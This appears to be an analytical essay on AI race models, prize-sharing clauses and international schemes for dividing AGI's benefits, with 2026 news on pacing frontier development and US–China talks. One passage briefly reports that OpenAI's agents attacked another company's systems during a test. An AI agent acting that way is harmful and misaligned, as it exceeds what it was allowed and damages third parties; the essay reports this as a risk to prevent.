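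Firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, each expects a payoff of only 0.33 without the clause, so signing makes sense for a firm that values the gift at just a third of what it would give up. Bova and colleagues advise against making a race more dangerous to get signatures, because the negotiations might fail and leave everyone in the more dangerous race.

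The firms could also wait to make an agreement until they know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and both firms value gifts at 70% of their own profits. If they agree to give away about 68% of the prize, the leader can choose complete safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the other firm's from 0.2 to 0.64, so a strong promise can benefit even the firm most likely to have to pay.

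Bova and colleagues conclude that firms that signed early would rarely want to leave after learning their positions. This looks too optimistic. In the standard example, a leader that had promised the whole prize and valued gifts at 70% would expect a payoff of 0.7 under the clause. Without the clause, it would expect more whenever its lead exceeded 0.35, which happens about two-thirds of the time. In those cases it would prefer a weaker clause, but it would also prefer no clause to the one it had signed.

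A leader is most tempted to abandon the clause when doing so causes the least harm. Without the clause, a leader ahead by more than 0.35 would take a risk of less than 30%, and one ahead by 0.5 or more would take no risk. In a close race, where the clause prevents the most danger, the leader would want to keep it.

### Objections to sharing the prize

A company may not invest in building AGI if it has to share what it earns. Suppose an attempt costs $500 billion and has a 20% chance of earning $3 trillion. The expected return is $600 billion, so selfish investors should fund it. If the winner had to give away half, the expected return would fall to $300 billion, and the investors should refuse.

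Bostrom considers a similar objection to rules that make developers share their ideas. He answers that some reasons to innovate would remain: companies do research partly to keep up with their field, copying takes time even when it is legal, and talented researchers like to publish work that builds their reputations. He accepts that investment might still fall. In a race to AGI, fewer teams and a later launch could make people safer, but the launch would come too late for those who died waiting. The race model can't be used to judge whether this trade-off would be worthwhile, because it treats each team's capability as fixed.

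The losing team may also doubt that it will receive its share. If the winner promised the loser 80% of what the winner had, but the loser thought there was only an even chance of payment, f would be 40%. With D at 0.2, the risk would then be 67% instead of 0, so a half-believed promise has much less than half the effect of a fully believed one.

Bova and colleagues reply that firms have so much to gain from a credible promise that they should work hard to find a way to make one, but they may not succeed. Exchanging shares before the launch would help, because a rival that already owned part of the winner would not depend on a later decision to pay. It would still depend on a very powerful company or state continuing to respect its ownership.

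Safety research that makes launches less risky can also lead teams to deploy stronger systems. Suppose a team could deploy a modest system with a 2% risk or a stronger one with a 20% risk, and chooses the modest one. If researchers reduce the stronger system's risk to 8%, the team may switch to it, quadrupling the risk it takes. Stafford and colleagues call this "risk compensation". In their model, two states learn more about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait.

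In this model, a safety improvement must be larger to reduce the overall risk when enmity is low. Rivals who strongly dislike each other are already using the most powerful version they can, so a safer version gives them little room to take more risk. Friendlier rivals have been holding back, and a safer version may lead them to stop. Sharing the prize could therefore make small safety improvements less useful by lowering enmity, but it would still be worth doing because higher enmity never reduces the risk in the model.

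In the simpler model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller lead always forces the leader to take more risk. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a capable and highly hostile state that is somewhat behind may be the most dangerous of all, because it can win only by cutting corners on safety. The risk can fall if that state catches up. Giving it a share of the gains might work better than trying to keep it behind.

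### What developers and governments said in 2026

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in each company, coordinating the pace among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and he wanted to gain this time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

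President Trump refused, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Taken literally, this means that the loser gets little or nothing, which would put enmity close to 1. Yet even at that level, a leader in the race model uses its whole lead for safety and still finishes first. If Trump is right that the United States is ahead, it has some time to use for safety.

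He may instead think there is little danger to reduce. Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that he called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". If so, he disagrees with Amodei mainly about the launch risk, and a promise to divide the gains differently would not change his mind.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. He acknowledged that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead over the nearest American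 competitor.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each wait delayed American progress by its full length and Chinese developers didn't wait, two to six waits would eliminate the American lead. The real delay would probably be shorter, because companies could keep working with older models.

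Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal on the same day. They want to limit how much more intelligent than people AI systems may become, and they want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before going further. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that, under the proposal, developers would share safety standards but keep competing.

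Common standards appeal to a leader because they need not change who wins. If a rule kept both teams' safety at 0.9 or higher, a leader ahead by 0.2 could be completely safe and still launch first. The second team would benefit only if it expected something from the leader's success. At an enmity of 0.5, the rule would raise its payoff from 0.2 to 0.5, but at an enmity of 1 it would get nothing with or without the rule. So a fairer division of the gains could make a rival more willing to accept such a rule, and less reckless without one.

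None of Amodei's three steps would give a losing rival a share. He also supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China and doing more to prevent the theft of AI models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would lengthen the American lead but might also increase China's enmity. If the lead doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would improve only from 0.2 to 0.25. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the call to slow down as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance.

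According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that Amodei's plan has no safeguard against the regulators themselves, and that the leading developers could write the rules and use them to shut out competitors. In the race model, fewer teams would usually reduce the risk but could also leave the profits with fewer people. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* reports that Representative Greg Casar instead wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would end the race only if every capable team obeyed it.

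### Which assumptions fit

The assumption that safety takes time fits these events well. Anthropic postponed a training run, and OpenAI says it paused training in September despite the competitive disadvantage. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that careful companies also attract better staff, which pushes their competitors to copy them. If he is right, some precautions make a team more capable and slow it down less than the model implies. He also accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is real.

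It is less clear that there will be a single winner. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. If the second developer to launch could still earn large profits and the second country could still defend itself, enmity would be lower than talk of winning suggests. But governments might still act on their fears, and teams' choices in the model depend on what they expect.

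In the model, also, only the winner can cause a disaster, and only by launching. But in July 2026, before anyone had launched AGI, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a test. Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents could do far more damage within 6 to 12 months. A developer in third place could cause such an accident, so making the leader feel secure would not be enough to prevent one.

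Teams in the model choose their level of safety once and cannot make binding agreements, whereas real developers can revise their plans every month and use outside evaluators to check each other's promises. Evaluators who reported on safety would make an agreement easier to enforce. If they also revealed exactly how close the race was, they might make it more dangerous until the developers reached an agreement.

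Enmity also varies between pairs of rivals, though every team in the model has the same value. Two American companies compete mostly for profit and credit, and they can share the profit by owning stakes in each other. The United States and China also compete for military power, so sharing profits would probably do more to calm a race between companies than one between countries.

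## Agreements between countries to share the benefits

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) argues that, until someone launches AGI, the United States and China each have a selfish reason to promise the other a share of the benefits, because neither can be sure of winning. A country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of having all of them. Once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

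### The case for agreeing early

The argument depends on diminishing returns: each extra slice of the gains is worth less to a country than the one before. Suppose a country values a share x of the gains at √x, so that everything is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. The country should prefer any guaranteed share above 4% to that gamble, because √0.04 is 0.2.

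In a winner-takes-all race, a country with an 80% chance of winning should accept any guaranteed share of the gains above 64%, and its weaker rival, with a 20% chance, should accept any share above 4%. These minimums add up to 68%, which leaves 32% to bargain over. Any deal that gives the weaker country between 4% and 36% is therefore better for both than the race. If it gets 20%, its expected utility rises from 0.2 to 0.45 and the stronger country's from 0.8 to 0.89. A reliable promise to share with the loser would also reduce enmity and so make the race safer.

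The loser of a real race would probably get something, such as cheaper goods and new medicines. If losing brought 5% of the gains, the weaker country should accept no less than 14%, and the stronger one no less than 68%. They could still make a deal, but they would have only 18% to bargain over.

A country that mainly wants to be ahead of its rival should refuse to trade a 20% chance of getting all the benefits for a guaranteed 20% share. The guaranteed share would leave the rival ahead with the other 80%, while the gamble offers a 20% chance of being ahead. Two countries that both want military superiority could still agree to share medicines and money, provided neither feared that the other would spend the money on weapons.

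The countries may also both expect to win. If each thinks its chance is 80%, each will demand at least 64%, which adds up to more than 100%. With this utility function, no deal is possible if both think their chances are above about 71%. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese chip makers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both governments are that confident, they may see little reason to make a deal.

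More information could also make a deal harder. If the leader's chance of winning rose from 80% to 95%, it would demand at least 90% of the gains, leaving the weaker country about 10% at most.

The biggest problem is making the winner pay. Handing over the promised 20% would leave it with 0.89 on this scale, instead of the 1 it would keep by breaking its promise. Before the launch it might fear retaliation or lost trade, but AGI could make it strong enough to ignore both.

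If the weaker country would keep its own side of the deal, it gains as long as it thinks there is at least a 31% chance that its rival would pay. This assumes that it continues its own project. If it slowed down in return for its rival's promise, it could lose both the race and the payment.

### Open global investment

Selling shares in AGI companies is one way to divide the gains before anyone has won the race to build it. In Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more regulated companies develop AGI, and people and governments anywhere may buy their shares. He thinks the present situation is already roughly like this, so the model is partly an argument against nationalising the developers. He intends it for the period before full superintelligence, after which he expects people to need new forms of government.

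Bostrom's main example is a single American company. Anyone could buy its ordinary shares, which carry one vote each. Other shares could carry 10 or 1,000 votes, and the company could reserve these for its founders or for citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. Rival governments could also invest, each up to perhaps 20%. If the Chinese government held 20% of the shares, it would be entitled to 20% of whatever the company paid out but would have far less than 20% of the voting power.

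The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also keep some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad, where the host could not easily seize them. Bostrom suggests data centres that run only while enough countries keep sending them a coded signal. If a data centre needed signals from five of nine countries, it would take five governments acting together to shut it down.

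He relies most on the investors. If politicians and rich families in many countries own shares, they will have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Mining companies that invest in countries with unreliable courts use the same method, taking on prominent local families as partners.

### Bostrom's comparison of inequality

Bostrom argues that this model would divide the gains less unequally than an American government project, and he uses the Gini coefficient to show it. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. To calculate it, line people up from poorest to richest and draw a curve of how much the poorest 10%, 20% and so on own between them, as a share of the total. If B is the area under the curve, the coefficient is

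G = 1 − 2B

Suppose the United States, with 4.2% of the world's people, owned AGI and shared it equally among its citizens. The Lorenz curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rise in a straight line to 100%. The area under it would be ½ × 0.042, or 0.021, so the Gini coefficient would be 1 − 2 × 0.021, or about 0.96. Nobody has directly measured the coefficient for world share ownership, but Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92. He starts from 0.89 for all wealth and raises it because shares are more concentrated. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own about 35% of all wealth but 54% of listed shares.

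Bostrom's estimate may be too low. Suppose the richest 1% of the world's people own 54% of all shares, the next 9% own the rest in equal amounts, and everyone else owns none. The Gini coefficient is then 0.94. If only one person in twenty owns any shares, it is 0.97, which is more unequal than the American project. But Bostrom is also generous to the American project in assuming that all citizens would have equal stakes. If the coefficient among Americans were 0.5, the American project's worldwide coefficient would be 0.98. Either arrangement could therefore be the more unequal one.

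The change that would help the poor most also hardly affects the Gini coefficient. If the United States owned everything but shared 1% of the gains equally among the world's people, the coefficient would fall only from 0.96 to 0.95. But if the gains were $1,000 trillion a year, each person would receive about $1,200 a year, more than doubling the income of someone living on $3 a day.

The Gini coefficient also doesn't depend on where the owners live. It would still be 0.96 if the 4.2% were chosen at random from every country. Bostrom points out that open investment would spread ownership across many more countries, several governments would tax the profits, and competition between developers would pass some of the gains on to customers. These points support his conclusion better than the Gini figures do.

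### Objections to open investment

The most obvious objection is that the poor own almost no shares. Bostrom admits this is unfair but asks what the realistic alternative is, since they would own no part of an American government project either. He adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them.

Buying a stake would be expensive. At Anthropic's value of $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, a country that wanted a stake equal to its share of the world's population would have had to pay about $213 per inhabitant. That is ten weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day, and the country would own part of only one developer. A country that buys late is still insured against missing out on AGI, but it should not expect a bargain, since the price already reflects expected profits.

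Early investors got a much better deal than later ones. A critic of Bostrom's paper says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion because he did not want to contribute to the danger from AI. He finds it hard to accept a model that legitimises huge fortunes for people who, in his view, made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that there should be a presumption against confiscating money that people invested under the existing rules, but he would allow higher taxes on the largest fortunes, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion.

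Another objection is that the host government could seize the company despite any promise not to. Bostrom answers that the United States has respected private property more reliably than its agreements with other countries. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating fully on atomic energy after the war. Congress ended this cooperation in 1946, after the bomb had been built, and Britain had to develop its own at great expense. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law, which leaves the other country with no remedy in American courts. But the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue.

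This argument is good for a Norwegian pension fund but weaker for the Chinese government, because American law also lets a president freeze foreign assets in a national emergency, and a race to AGI could easily produce one. Fair compensation may also be a poor substitute for what the owner has lost. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux money for the Black Hills. The award is now worth about $2 billion with interest, but the Sioux have refused it because they want the land back. A country might likewise not accept money in place of its share of AGI.

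The host could also let foreigners keep their shares but forbid exports. Foreign shareholders would then collect dividends from a system that their own hospitals were not allowed to use. Bostrom accepts that this could happen and would give rivals a reason to build AGI themselves. He claims only that this reason would be stronger if they could not invest at all. He concedes that, for now, owning shares is "certainly not enough" to make a rival give up, though it might be enough if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous.

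One critic asked whether the model would work in China, where investors have less protection. Bostrom replied that weaker protection makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. That is fair, but the country most likely to overtake the United States is also one where foreign investors would have the least reason to trust the arrangement.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Governments could instead own the developer together. MacAskill sets out a plan for this in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), and models it on Intelsat, an organisation that many countries set up to build a global satellite communications network. Members invested in it, earned a return and had votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. The United States dominated it at first but gradually lost influence to the other members.

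The founding members of the new project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. All members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

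The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15%. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy 23% in stages. The remaining 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither attack the members nor train frontier models without permission. The project would divide half of this share equally among those countries and half according to population.

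Suppose the project paid out $3 trillion a year, and 190 countries containing all the world's people were in good standing. Peru would receive about $41 per person and India about $19. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would receive almost $80,000 per person. The United States would receive about $4,500 per person, though it would also have paid for its stake. The nurse in Peru would receive the $41 only if her government passed it on.

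Countries in good standing would also get cheap access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. These benefits could easily be worth more to them than the money. Other countries could not trade in anything related to AI.

Only countries could vote, and their votes would be proportional to their ownership, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what goals to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. However, the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits the requirement for the founders' agreement. Under that draft, if companies bought the whole 23% and votes were counted only among countries, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the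 votes, which is just enough to make every major decision alone.

Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have switches that could turn the data centres off. The project would also encrypt its models and give each founder part of the key. MacAskill wants these measures to stop the United States from taking over once AGI exists. They might work for a while, but an American government with a working AGI could use it to try to disable the switches or build a copy.

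He thinks the United States might join to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. He admits such threats look unlikely today, and would become plausible only if leaders believed AGI was close and could leave their countries powerless. The Soviet Union responded to the original Intelsat by setting up a competitor, Intersputnik, and China might respond to this one similarly.

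MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. He tentatively prefers it to the alternatives, mainly because it could prevent both a race and a dictatorship by one country. He worries mainly that the project would be slow and badly run, and would put too much power in one place.

### Sharing without joint ownership

A leading country could share a great deal while keeping full ownership of its developers. GovAI's report on international benefit sharing, by Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, describes three things such a country could share: the resources for building and running AI, access to finished systems, and profits.

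Access is probably the cheapest of these to provide. For example, the developer could let Peru's health ministry use a medical system at cost while keeping it on American computers under American supervision. The nurse's patients could benefit within weeks. But the developer could cut off access overnight, and Peru would have no shares or vote.

Money is easier to direct to the poorest. If the leading country's developers made $3 trillion a year in profits and the country passed on 1%, the poorest tenth of the world's people would share $30 billion a year, or about $37 each. That $30 billion is a tenth of what MacAskill's project would set aside for countries in good standing, but none of it would have to go to rich countries.

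Sharing resources, such as advanced chips, would make the recipients more independent. It is also the riskiest of these options for the leading country, since a government with enough chips could train a dangerous model or enter the race itself.

Markets would spread some benefits without any agreement. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes this passive spread from deliberate sharing. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that on current trends billions of people may get no meaningful access to the benefits.

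The leading country could also share benefits as part of a bargain, offering access or money to governments that accept safety inspections and agree not to steal its models. This would give it a strategic reason to share with China, but only a moral reason to share with a small country like Peru, which has no AGI project and therefore little to offer in return.

### How the proposals compare

| | Open global investment | Intelsat-style project | Sharing access or revenue |
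|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Shareholders in many countries, most of them well off, and the host's treasury | Mainly the United States, then its partners, with a small share for all countries in good standing | Whoever the agreement names, which could include the poorest |
| Would the powerful accept it? | Founders and investors probably would; the host may not want to give up its powers | Developers would probably resist; the United States might agree if it thought AGI was near | Probably, if the amounts are small |
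| Would it survive the launch? | Fairly likely for investors from friendly countries, much less so for rivals | Only if the other members could really switch the system off | Only while the leading country wants it to |
| Time to set up | Partly in place already; stronger protection needs new laws or treaties | Probably years, unless a crisis speeds it up | Months for access contracts, longer for a treaty on revenue |

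Of these arrangements, only the Intelsat-style project would give other governments real control over the launch, which also makes it the hardest to set up. Open investment is the most likely to survive, because it relies on laws that courts already enforce and on owners who would fight to keep their shares. But access to medicine would help the nurse and her patients far more than a right to buy shares she can't afford.

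Governments can combine these approaches. The United States could let foreigners keep buying shares and offer medical systems abroad at cost while it negotiates over joint control. Bostrom likewise suggests starting with an ordinary company and adding treaties when they become politically possible.

### Waiting for an agreement, or launching without one

Negotiations cause no extra deaths if they take place while developers are still building AGI. If a finished system has to wait for the negotiations to end, a year's delay could lead to up to 62 million deaths, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day.

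Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on the launch risk. If the risk is 20% and a year of safety work cuts it by a tenth, that work prevents 164 million expected deaths, and diplomats could use the year to negotiate without increasing deaths overall. If the risk is only 2%, the same progress prevents 16 million, so waiting a year for a treaty could lead to about 46 million more deaths overall. A fairer division of the benefits would have to be very valuable to justify that, especially if the leading country could launch now and share access to the treatments anyway.

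A country that is behind may also drag out the talks to gain time. A deadline or a temporary agreement would help. MacAskill's draft treaty is temporary, since its members would have to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, involves a much longer wait. As 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research, and inspect each other to make sure. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of safety work in which the technology's power spreads more widely. Ten years of deaths at today's rate would come to about 620 million. The wait would probably be responsible for far fewer, because AI that leaves only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s could presumably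 improve medicine too.

If the leading country launches without an agreement, the others lose most of their bargaining power. The Dutch can threaten to withhold chip-making machines only while the United States needs them. Foreigners could still buy shares, but at a price that reflected the successful launch. The winner might still choose to share the benefits.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about politics within a country. Today, almost all Americans might agree that no small group should be able to take full control of the government. Once it becomes clear who could gain such power from AI, those people will have a reason to resist any limits on that power.

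### The US–China dialogue

Talks between the United States and China began badly. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

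Presidents Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In September they met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The US government calls the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue.

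Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the dialogue officially covers AI's benefits as well as its risks, but the subjects officials have described are nearly all about safety. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report on a speech Bessent gave in November, lists incident warnings, methods for testing new models, and keeping people in charge of the technology. Bessent has also spoken of keeping advanced models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. None of this would give either country a share of the other's profits.

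The experts VOA interviewed did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation, and Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead. Even for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to mention. McGuire thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

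On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. This was the opposite of sharing resources, and China objected.

There they agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, Bessent told CNBC afterwards. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Such agreements could build some of the trust that a larger bargain would need. But Bessent also said that American developers must keep their lead, because he sees it as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

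Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China and have no part in these talks. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which would at least give other governments a voice. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to deal with import duties and the future of their tariff truce.
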